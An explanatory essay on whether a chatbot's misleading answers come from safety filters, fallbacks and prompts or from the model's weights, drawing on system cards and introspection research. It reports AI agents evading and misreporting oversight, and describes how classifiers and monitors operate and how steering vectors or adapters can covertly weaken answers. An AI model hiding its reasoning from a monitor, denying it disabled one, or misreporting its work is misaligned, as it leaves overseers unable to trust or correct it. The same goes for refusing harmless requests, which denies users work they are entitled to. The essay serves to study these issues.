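# Whether a chatbot's deception comes from a safety layer or from the model itself

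## What a user is talking to, and what counts as deception

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are built on a large language model, a neural network that continues a text one short piece at a time. Training sets the numbers inside the network, called weights, which determine how the model responds to a given input. A company that sells a chatbot usually adds to the model. It places instructions before the user's message, runs other programs that look for dangerous requests, and sometimes sends a message to a different model, while the user sees one name and one text box.

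People disagree about which of these components to blame when a chatbot misleads someone. One popular view is that the underlying model would give a straight answer, but a safety filter overrides it. Johnston-Kent writes in *When AI “Safety” Breaks Trust*, an essay on the programmers' site dev.to, that the model may know the answer but a filter "can muzzle it or force it down a detour". The view has some basis, because companies do run filters and the filters do misfire. Johnston-Kent also complains that replies dictated by policy tend to sound like any other reply, which leaves users unsure which kind they are reading. But the essay relies on users' complaints and doesn't compare any model with and without its filter, so it is evidence only that people hold this belief.

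The opposite view is that the deception comes from the model itself. On this view, a model trained on human writing, including lies, and then on the approval of human raters is not particularly disposed to tell the truth, and the filters only block its worst output. This view is also based on real features of how companies build chatbots. Which view fits a particular answer depends on what each component can do to a text.

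### One message, start to finish

Suppose a parent types, "My daughter chewed a castor bean from the garden. How dangerous is that?" The question is ordinary and urgent, but awkward for an automated safety system to handle because castor beans contain ricin, a poison that comes up in discussions of biological weapons.

The company's software puts a system prompt in front of the user's question before the model processes it. This prompt holds instructions from the developer or operator (a name, a tone, subjects to avoid), and users often cannot see it. The model receives the instructions, the earlier conversation and the new question as one long input, so a changed instruction can shift the probability of every word that follows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a standard prompt, used in all the company's own products, that is meant to prevent certain kinds of deceptive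 behaviour. An instruction can also encourage deception. Early in 2026 a Reddit user posted a screenshot of what was supposedly a system prompt for GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI was about to remove from ChatGPT. According to The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine's Day*, the text told the model to present the change as "positive, safe, and beneficial". The screenshot may be fake. If it were real, the company would have chosen the slant of the model's answers, although the weights would still have produced every sentence.

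However, instructions only partly control a model's behaviour. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) review ways of constraining a model and point out that a prompt can request a behaviour but not guarantee it, and that small changes of wording can produce quite different replies.

Next, a safety classifier may examine the parent's question. This is a separate system, usually smaller than the main model, that scores a request or an answer. Other software then compares the score with a threshold. Some classifiers are language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input classifier that treats the job as predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), because that resembles what the underlying network already learned to do. Such a network could in principle write a paragraph, but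 the surrounding software uses only its score. The second-stage monitor in GPT-6 Astra is a reasoning model that sorts a response into a category of threat, and the system likewise uses only the category and a decision whether to block.

The company's engineers decide what happens above the threshold, and one option is to swap the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology classifier fires on a request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. This is called a fallback. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, then narrowed the classifier in August 2026, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Everyday health questions should now mostly get through, while toxicology still triggers a fallback, and a question about castor beans is close to both.

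OpenAI has used a router, a component that chooses which model answers, with a different trigger. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the system might switch to another model for single messages on sensitive and emotional topics. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) gives the example of signs of acute distress, which a frightened parent might well show. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported that OpenAI later withdrew the router for users of its free and Go plans but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. The router doesn't write any of the answer, but the model it switches to has different weights, knowledge and habits, and someone used to the first model may mistake the change for evasiveness.

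Whichever model receives the question computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Each step produces activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. An operator can also alter these, for example by adding a fixed vector that pushes the output in a chosen direction. Anthropic at first planned hidden safeguards of roughly this sort for some Fable 5 requests (quoted in Willison, 2026), but then replaced them with a fallback.

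A further classifier can score the answer while it is still appearing. *Constitutional Classifiers* chose a somewhat less accurate design for this because it made it simpler to show the answer token by token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property. The probe takes its input from Claude Sonnet 4, the model being protected, and its score determines which exchanges go to a second classifier. The final verdict uses the average of the two scores. The researchers set the threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. OpenAI's system pauses the text on its way to the user while a separate check for harmful content runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. All of these systems can delay or stop an answer, but they can't rewrite "castor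 beans are poisonous" as "castor beans are harmless".

When a filter blocks a reply, the system has to show something else, which adds new text to the conversation. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) put classifiers around a chatbot and, when one fired, displayed a canned reply that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say." This could be literally false, since the chatbot might have had a definite reply that the classifier rejected. The canned text then joined the conversation history, so the model's later replies continued from a sentence it had not produced. A company can also have a flagged answer rewritten. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline in which another model replaces a flagged answer with a safer one, and the filter checks the replacement once before the user sees it. This recovered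 most of the blocked conversations, though some rewrites on sensitive subjects left out support information that could have mattered for safety. In the parent's case, a rewrite might leave out the advice to ring a poison centre.

A false sentence on the screen must therefore come from a notice written in advance, a substitute model (including a rewriter), the original model under altered instructions or with altered activations, or the original model with no intervention. It cannot come from the classifier. Where a monitor gives the user an explanation for a pause, as OpenAI's does in some products, that explanation is best treated as a notice too.

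### Filters around the weights and training inside them

A safety layer is everything a company adds around the weights at the time of use to limit harmful answers. The bare model is the weights run without added classifiers, routing or product instructions. Companies also use safety training, which changes the weights so that the model itself refuses or softens certain answers. Users often attribute this behaviour to the safety layer, although it belongs to the bare model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals alongside system-level classifiers. For biology, OpenAI deliberately trains the two separately so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests.

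Safety training comes late in a model's development. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁ of a document, it assigns a probability to the next one, xₜ, and training adjusts the weights to raise the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over a huge collection. This sum doesn't measure whether a sentence is true, so training can teach the model to predict a false claim that people often repeat. Xu and colleagues, who started from a chatbot trained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples, observed that such models also pick up the offensive language in their data.

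Learning from human feedback comes next. Usually, people compare several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the chatbot's weights so that its answers score higher on predicted approval. To limit how far the chatbot drifts, developers often subtract a penalty from that score that grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from their earlier values. In a variant called Constitutional AI, the chatbot criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, which replaces some of the human judgments. Ramnauth and colleagues note that the preferences reflect the raters' assumptions and biases, and that the resulting models still tend to refuse harmless requests.

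Reinforcement learning is the more general method. The system makes an attempt and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. The reward can come from human feedback or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they reply. Because the reward depends only on what the check measures, it can lead to reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task as intended.

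For someone tracing the source of an answer, the practical difference is that an operator can switch off a classifier without changing the model's weights, while undoing the effects of training requires different weights. Developers sometimes keep a helpful-only model for this reason, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. OpenAI ran some of Astra's biology tests on such a version. Both kinds of safeguard usually operate together. Hu and colleagues found that checking only the responses gave users more acceptable answers than checking only the questions. They attribute this partly to the model's own training, which already enabled it to respond safely to many requests that a filter on the questions would have blocked.

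Some safety measures depend on both the model's weights and something outside them. OpenAI trained into Astra a second, stricter set of refusals that the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky, so an external signal activates behaviour the model learned in training. Classifiers can also take part in training. Xu and colleagues ran one over their training data and, wherever it flagged a message, replaced the target reply with a change of subject ("How about we talk about Paddleboarding?"). After training, the model still changed the subject without the classifier, a result they called "baked-in" safety. A developer can get a similar effect in reinforcement learning by making a classifier's score part of the reward, so that answers scored as harmful receive a lower reward and training adjusts the weights accordingly. In either case, removing every filter from the finished product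 would not reveal that a classifier had helped shape the model's behaviour.

### Error, refusal, deception, lie and manipulation

People use these words loosely when they talk about chatbots, and much of the disagreement over blame comes from treating a refusal or a mistake as a lie. The parent's question can illustrate all of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A false statement that reflects a gap or mistake in what the system has learned | "The poison in castor beans is solanine," from a model that has mixed them up with green potatoes |
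| Refusal | An open statement that no answer will follow | "I can't help with questions about toxins." |
| Undisclosed withholding | Leaving out relevant information with no sign that anything is missing | Advice to rinse the child's mouth, and silence about ricin because an instruction bars the subject |
| Deception | Output that leads a user to a false belief and that the system has learned, or that someone has set it up, to produce | "Most children who taste garden plants are fine," from a model whose training rewarded reassurance |
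| Lie | A statement that contradicts what the model's other answers or internal states indicate it takes to be true | "Castor beans are not poisonous," from a model that describes ricin correctly elsewhere |
| Manipulation | Steering someone by working on feelings or weaknesses instead of giving reasons | "Only a nervous parent would ring a doctor about this." |

The definition of deception requires both an effect on the user and an origin in the system. The origin requirement excludes accidents. It does not require the model to intend anything, which would be very hard to establish, and it covers a company that writes a misleading instruction as well as a model that learned a misleading habit. Deception can consist entirely of true sentences, like the one about garden plants, and a lie may deceive nobody if the user knows better. The canned "I'm not sure what to say" may well deceive, but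 it is not a lie in this sense because it doesn't come from a model whose knowledge it could contradict.

Withholding information becomes deception when the omission creates a false belief. OpenAI tests for something close to this by giving a model a task that would normally require a web search while the search tool is broken, then counting how often the final message fails to mention the problem. A reader of that message would naturally assume the model had searched. Manipulation doesn't require a falsehood. The alleged GPT-4o prompt would come close to manipulation if genuine, because according to the same report it also told the model to guide users toward satisfaction with the replacement.

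Lies are the hardest of these to measure. A model's own word can't establish what it believes, so "takes to be true" has to be shorthand for a pattern across its answers or in its activations. OpenAI's less demanding test of deception in programming tasks counts misleading claims in the final message, such as a false report that the model had completed an action or verified a result. This is sensible, because a false report misleads the programmer whatever its cause. But some of the cases may be mistakes, where the model had lost track of what it had done.

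### What it means for a part to be the cause

Saying that one component caused a misleading answer means claiming that the answer would have been different if that component had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Engineers can often test this by changing only that component and comparing the answers.

OpenAI did so for a related kind of misbehaviour. It placed several models in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions and chances to do damage, and ran each model with and without a policy telling it when to stop and ask for the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, produced a harmful or unauthorised outcome in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. The weights were the same in both runs, so the missing policy caused the difference, which was largest for unauthorised transactions (38.0% against 7.4%). The policy mattered much less for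 Astra, whose rate was 3.4% without it and 3.0% with it. The gap between the two models without the policy, 18.8% against 3.4%, comes from their weights. Blame therefore can't be divided into fixed shares between the instructions and the model, because the effect of an instruction depends on the model's weights.

OpenAI runs its deception tests without the standard prompt that is meant to discourage deception in its products. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its programming work about four times as often as Astra did. The tasks were chosen to provoke dishonesty, so the ratio is not a guide to everyday use, but it does suggest that the models' weights give them different tendencies to mislead. Measuring how much the standard prompt suppresses deception would require running the same tasks again with the prompt restored.

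A filter can cause a false or misleading answer, in this sense, without writing it. Suppose that the classifier flags the parent's question, and a weaker model takes over and wrongly says that the bean is harmless. The weaker model wrote the answer, but if the first model would have answered correctly, the classifier's flag made the difference, and the parent has some reason to blame the filter. The same can happen without a change of model. Some systems discard a flagged draft and generate another, and if the filter rejects a frank draft and passes a vague and misleading one, it has caused a deception. Because models usually choose their words partly at random, a single pair of answers is weak evidence of the filter's effect. A test has to compare how often misleading answers occur with and without the filter over many runs.

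The two popular views can be tested by removing the filter while keeping the weights, instructions and question the same. If the filter is overriding an honest model, a true answer should replace the false one. If the model is dishonest and the filter merely restrains it, the false answer should remain, perhaps along with worse ones. The same chatbot could fit the first prediction on one question and the second on another. A falsehood could also survive the removal of every filter but disappear in a version of the model that never had safety training. That result would fit neither view, because safety training would have caused the falsehood by changing the model's weights.

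## First checks on the chatbot's own account and the response record

Someone who suspects that a safety filter produced an answer can ask the chatbot whether one did. The chatbot will usually reply fluently, but either a yes or a no is weak evidence. A classifier's score goes to the company's software, and the model doesn't receive it unless that software adds a note to the conversation. The model answers this question like any other, from the text it has received, which now includes the user's suspicion.

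The question may also go to the wrong model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that after a fallback in the Claude apps, the conversation stays with the less capable model until the user switches back. If the parent who asked about the castor bean then asks, "Why did you dodge my question?", the substitute answers, and it has no access to what happened inside the first model. Programmers use Claude through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model and receiving its answers. Anthropic's API documentation page *Refusals and fallback* says that the API drops the reasoning the first model produced before replying, because a substitute usually can't read it.

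A model can be wrong about which model it is. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review part of the system card (a developer's published report on its tests) for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. In its review, Mythos Preview described the subject as "my alignment properties", and Anthropic added a note saying that this was a mistake, because the tests were of Mythos 5.

### Blaming a filter that wasn't there

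The same system card describes agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, that themselves blamed a filter when their processes were shut down. Several Mythos 5 agents were working on mathematics problems, and some had accidentally started in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limited allowance of API requests. Agents began killing the processes of others that were using the same resources. To avoid this, some started new processes under disguised names, launched decoys and wrote scripts to kill duplicates. Some also adopted what they called a "disguised vocabulary" because they assumed that a keyword filter was scanning their reasoning and shutting them down. Anthropic says this assumption was incorrect. Other copies of the same model had killed the processes.

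Anthropic observed this only once, so we can't infer how often it happens. But the agents, much like a chatbot that a user questions about a filter, had good evidence that something had stopped them and very little evidence of what it was. They gave a familiar explanation. Models can also misreport safeguards in the other direction. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied removing its own monitor, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

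The reasons chatbots give for refusing need similar caution. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) groups these reasons into content length, content policy, misinformation and legal risk. Because models gave different reasons for similar material, the study treats the reasons as phrases learned in training and does not assume they describe how a model reached its decision. A chatbot that cites "content policy" may be repeating a phrase from its safety training when no filter was triggered.

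*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that the style of a refusal depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and two older Llama models from Meta gave none in 68% and 77%. The newer models mostly gave ethical reasons that blamed the user's request. The study suggests that the bare refusals may reflect cruder safety training. The difference between an old chatbot's curt "I can't help with that" and a new one's short lecture could therefore come entirely from the models' weights rather than from different filters.

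### Experiments on introspection

Despite these failures, a model might have some access to its own internal states, so what it outputs about itself isn't necessarily all invented. Researchers can test for this access by changing a state and checking whether the model's report changes with it. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it processed a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a vector representing bread. Lindsey then told the model that thoughts might be injected, asked whether it detected an "injected thought", and added the vector to its activations while it answered.

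A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and then named that concept correctly. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released models made no false reports in 100 trials. The vectors might simply have pushed the model towards answering yes, so Lindsey also injected them during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it did not answer yes more often.

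This is evidence that an internal state can cause an accurate report about that state. However, the model failed on about four trials in five, even though Lindsey had explained the procedure to it. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey also tried a question closer to what an ordinary user might ask, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment. Affirmative answers rose from 20% to 42% with an injection, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Lindsey also warns that models may make up other details in a successful reply, such as how the injection felt.

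In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's previous reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the bread vector into the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text, so someone who can alter the activations can get a model to claim a word it did not choose. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* that ten models, on average, claimed as intentional 25.3% of replies that someone else had begun for them. They also found that several Qwen models almost always denied tampering, whether or not it had occurred.

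A chatbot's denial may also be a default it learned in training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on Gemma3-27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. With pretraining alone, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its reports were useless for detection. After the later stages of training, false reports fell to zero, but the model detected only 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength. The researchers then removed a direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusing requests. Detection rose to 63.8%, and false reports rose to 7.3%.

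The same study found that some features inside the network respond to an injection by suppressing other features that would otherwise promote the answer "No". If the suppression is too weak, the model denies the injection even though the network has detected it. The study also examined OLMo, a model whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. OLMo became able to tell an injection from an ordinary trial when developers trained it to prefer one answer over another, not when they trained it to imitate example answers. Training therefore seems to create much of the ability to report an injection as well as a tendency to deny one. A model's denial is poor evidence that nothing interfered with its answer.

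Researchers also dispute what the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested open models from the Qwen and Llama families with 821 concepts. The models made no false reports in 80 control trials, but after correctly detecting an injection they often named the wrong concept. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argued that a model could pass Lindsey's test just by detecting that something was unusual, since only the injected trials were unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these trials as injections. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was an available answer, neither model could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection.

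Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which a model predicts labels that researchers have computed from its activations. A simple classifier that used only the input words predicted the labels about as well, so success in that test required no inside knowledge. The same objection applies when a chatbot says that a filter affected its answer about poisons, because anyone who knew the topic could have guessed that. The statement would be stronger evidence if it included something an outsider could not infer, such as which classifier fired, but the model normally has no access to that information.

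*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an unusual internal state can itself be introspection, as long as the model's report depends on that state through a route inside the network and doesn't directly translate the state into words. The disagreement is partly about the word "introspection", which Singh and colleagues use more strictly, to require that the network represent facts about its own states. They accept that developers could probably train a model to distinguish the two kinds of interference. For a user, it matters more that all these experiments alter the model's activations or its text. A classifier that only scores an answer alters neither, so even a model with perfect introspection would have nothing to detect. A model might sometimes notice an operator steering its activations, but even then its report may identify the wrong source.

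### Explanations of an answer

Asking "Why did you say that?" can be more useful than asking about filters, because it is about how the model itself handled the question. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple test. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and judges this generous. The researchers then add the word "secretly". If the model's judgment changes, that word must have caused the change, so a faithful explanation has to mention the secrecy.

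Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large test of this kind on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as which answer somebody favoured. Where a hint had changed the answer, Young checked whether the model's chain of thought acknowledged it. Across 41,832 runs, the acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. Young cites an earlier study by other researchers that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

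Most users see the final answer but not the whole chain of thought. A keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. These figures don't establish Young's conclusion that models suppress the acknowledgment, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning behind it, and a keyword search can mistake a mention of the hint for an admission of using it. The scoring method also matters, since three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Still, someone who reads only the final answer will miss many influences that the chain of thought mentions.

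The best case for asking a model to explain itself comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, then a reader of the explanation should get better at predicting what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer about a slightly different patient, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. If A₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

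(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for instance, the score is 9/30, or 0.3.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores ranging from 0.11 to 0.365 over 7,000 pairs of questions. A model's own explanations helped more than those from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outside observer lacks.

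A model's explanations of its own choices can also mislead. For each model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, faced a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so that principle cannot explain both choices.

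A model that decides well may still describe its decisions poorly, so the accuracy of a chatbot's answers doesn't indicate how accurately it describes itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeats an experiment in which researchers train a model to weigh the features of a choice in a particular way and then ask it what weights it used. Partway through training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.82 on its decisions but only about 0.25 on the faithfulness of its reports. Later in training the scores were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report on itself. Two smaller models ended with negative faithfulness scores despite deciding well.

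A sensible way to use a chatbot's explanation is to test a prediction based on it. If the chatbot says it played down the danger of the castor bean because the parent sounded frightened, the parent, or preferably someone with more time, can ask the same question calmly in a new conversation. If the answer doesn't change over several attempts, the explanation was probably wrong.

Asking a chatbot for its hidden reasoning word for word can trigger a filter. Anthropic says that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have classifiers that block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, with no fallback to another model, but that a conversational "why did you do that?" is unaffected. The user learns nothing about the earlier answer from such a block, because the new request triggered it.

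### What the response record contains

The company's software has the information that the model lacks, and returns some of it with each answer, as structured data in the API and as notices in an app. Anthropic documents these signs for its recent Claude models. The details differ at other companies, so the table applies only to Claude.

| Sign | Where it appears | What it establishes | What its absence leaves open |
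|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a switch, with a label naming the model that answered | Claude apps | A classifier flagged the request, and the named model answered | Training or instructions may have made the original model evasive |
| `stop_reason` of `refusal` | API | A classifier declined the request or stopped the answer partway | The model may have refused in its own words, or a fallback model may have answered |
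| Category in `stop_details` | API | Which policy area the classifier matched | Some classifier refusals never have a category |
| `model` field | API | Which model produced the returned message | Always present, but a streamed reply can open with the name of a model that did not finish it |
| `fallback` block | API | Where one model's output gives way to another's, and why | A later message may have gone straight to the fallback model |
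| `fallback_message` entry in `usage.iterations` | API | A fallback model ran | The application may have sent the question to another model as a separate request |

Suppose an application sends the parent's question to Claude Fable 5 through the API and a biology classifier fires. With no fallback set up, the response has empty content, a `stop_reason` of `refusal` and the category `bio`. It may also include a short human-readable explanation. The category identifies the policy area and does not mean the request was dangerous, since Anthropic acknowledges that beneficial life sciences work can trigger it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, with a wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says users experience this as the model refusing reasonable requests.

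If the application has requested automatic fallback, the response's `model` field names the substitute, a `fallback` block names both models and the category, and `usage.iterations` lists the two attempts. The final `stop_reason` is `end_turn`, as it is for any completed answer, so someone who checks only that field would conclude that no filter had intervened. Software that looks for errors also misses plain refusals, because they arrive with the standard HTTP success code.

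Later messages are easier to misread. After a fallback, the API can send the rest of the conversation directly to the substitute, and this routing lasts about an hour. These later responses contain no `fallback` block, because no model declined on that turn. The evidence that the substitute answered is in the `model` field and in a `fallback_message` entry with no attempt by the requested model beside it. If the parent follows up with "So she'll be fine?" and gets a false reassurance, the substitute wrote it.

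Two models can also write parts of the same reply. When the server streams an answer, sending it piece by piece, a classifier may stop the first model partway through. The substitute then continues from the text already on the screen, and the `fallback` block marks where it starts, so any false sentence after that point came from the substitute. Without streaming, the API discards the unfinished text and the substitute starts again without seeing it. The response still includes the discarded draft's tokens in the count for the first attempt, but not its text, so a programmer can't tell from this response whether the classifier suppressed a true answer.

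If no substitute takes over, the user may see only part of a response. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows a response in which some text arrives before the `refusal` stop reason, and the company tells developers to discard such text. An application that leaves it on the screen could display "Most children who taste garden plants are fine" without the warning that would have come next. The cutoff would then make the model's true sentence misleading.

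In the Claude apps, fallback is on by default for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but API customers have to ask for it. Anthropic says that app users always see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Flagged cybersecurity requests to either model go to Opus 4.8. Some biology requests to Opus 5.5, including ones in toxicology, go to Opus 5, which has no biology fallback of its own. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Fable 5 would notify users of a block and send the request to Opus 4.8, but its biology requests now go to Opus 5. It is therefore better to read the label than to assume which model answered. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation and the classifier's action is hard to miss.

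The notice doesn't identify the text that set off the classifier, and users may guess wrong. The checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations, web search results and attached files. A document the user has never opened can therefore cause a switch, even when the user's question is harmless.

Many people use Claude through another company's product, where they see only what that company chooses to display. Intermediate software may also change the labels in the response record. For example, Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a final classifier refusal as `content_filter`, while Anthropic's own record uses `refusal`. A developer who searches Inspect's logs for Anthropic's term would wrongly conclude that there were no classifier refusals.

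Records of this kind can suggest that most refusals come from the model rather than from a filter. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, where the requests came from categories such as violent and sex-related crime, models complied fully or partly 21% of the time. In 2% of cases, an API error showed that a safety filter had blocked the request. Nearly all of the rest were refusals in the model's reply. The proportions would differ for everyday questions, and the count would miss any filter that returned an ordinary-looking refusal instead of an error.

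Suppose the record for the parent's question shows one attempt by the requested model, an ordinary stop reason, and the answer "Castor beans are harmless." Then none of the documented classifier interventions replaced or cut off that answer. Unless the operator used an intervention that leaves no sign, the requested model wrote the sentence, under whatever system prompt the operator had given it. These fields don't include the system prompt, and they can't show whether the model had learned that castor beans are poisonous.

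## When an added layer misleads the user

In June 2026 Anthropic launched a safeguard designed to be invisible to users. It applied to requests to Claude Fable 5 for help with frontier model development, the work of building the most capable language models. This is the strongest case for blaming an added layer, because Anthropic itself described the safeguard in the first version of the model's 319-page system card, so the evidence doesn't rest on anyone's guess about an odd reply.

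Willison (2026) reproduces the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The passage's examples of the restricted work are building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure that spreads one training job over many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness on these requests through methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", and that users would not see this. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

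Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't mention the hidden safeguard. In it, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), and promised to tell users whenever one of them passed a request to Opus 4.8. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the statement that caused the outcry was on page 13 of the system card.

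### How to weaken an answer

The passage lists the methods without describing them, but all are established techniques. They differ in how much they rely on the model's own trained behaviour to carry out the plan.

Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 why a training job on a thousand chips keeps stalling, and pastes in a long log. With prompt modification, software changes this text before the model processes it. The software might add an instruction to give only a general overview, or cut the part of the log that records the fault. An added instruction works only if the model follows it, and the model may mention it in the reply because it is part of the input. Cutting the log doesn't depend on the model's compliance, and the model then answers as well as it can from incomplete information.

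A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's activations, as Lindsey did to inject "bread" into Claude. To weaken an answer, an engineer could subtract the model's average activations on precise engineering answers from its average activations on vague ones. If v is the result and h is the model's ordinary activation at that layer, the software replaces h with

h′ = h + αv,

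where α sets the strength of the push. The rest of the network computes the next token from h′, so a vector that points from precise answers towards vague ones makes vague wording more probable. The weights stay as they were, and there is no written instruction for the model to quote or refuse. If α is too small the answer barely changes, and if it is too large the text becomes incoherent.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra numbers, often called an adapter, and leaves the original weights fixed. A common version, low-rank adaptation, replaces a large table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner tables. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. A company could train B and A on examples of mediocre answers and then add them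 only for flagged requests. Because the operator can remove this adapter as easily as a filter, it is part of the safety layer, but while it is in place the model in effect runs on different weights.

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) contains some evidence of what these methods did inside the model. It describes the original safeguard as a runtime modification of Claude's capabilities. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in copies of Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. The launched version did not increase the signs of distress. The failures suggest that the prototypes disrupted the model's reasoning and didn't just trim the finished text. They don't show how much worse the launched version made answers, and neither does the 0.03% estimate, which only measures how much traffic the safeguard would affect.

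### True sentences and a false impression

The weakened answer the engineer receives might correctly explain that training jobs often stall because of slow storage, network congestion or an uneven division of work, and recommend checking each. Without the safeguard, Fable 5 might have identified one faulty network connection recorded in the log. Instead, the engineer reasonably believes that the log contains no better clue, or that the best model on the market can't find one, and may spend a week testing storage.

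This is deception by omission but not a lie, and Anthropic had set up the system to give such answers without a warning. Anthropic's openness about its other safeguards would have made the false belief more likely, because someone who had seen Fable 5 hand off a biology question with a notice would take the absence of a notice to mean that nothing had interfered.

Anthropic's published policy could still leave users deceived, because page 13 disclosed only that some answers would be weaker, not which ones. Readers of that page also had to consider the safeguard as a possible cause of any poor answer about machine learning. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*, complained that Anthropic's filters were already affecting its work on running models on graphics chips. The complaint doesn't establish whether the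 cause was the hidden safeguard, a visible classifier or an ordinary failure of the model. Understanding AI reported a similar worry about academic benchmarking. If the safeguard lowered Fable 5's score on a test, researchers would publish that score as a measure of the model's ability.

### The criticism and the reversal

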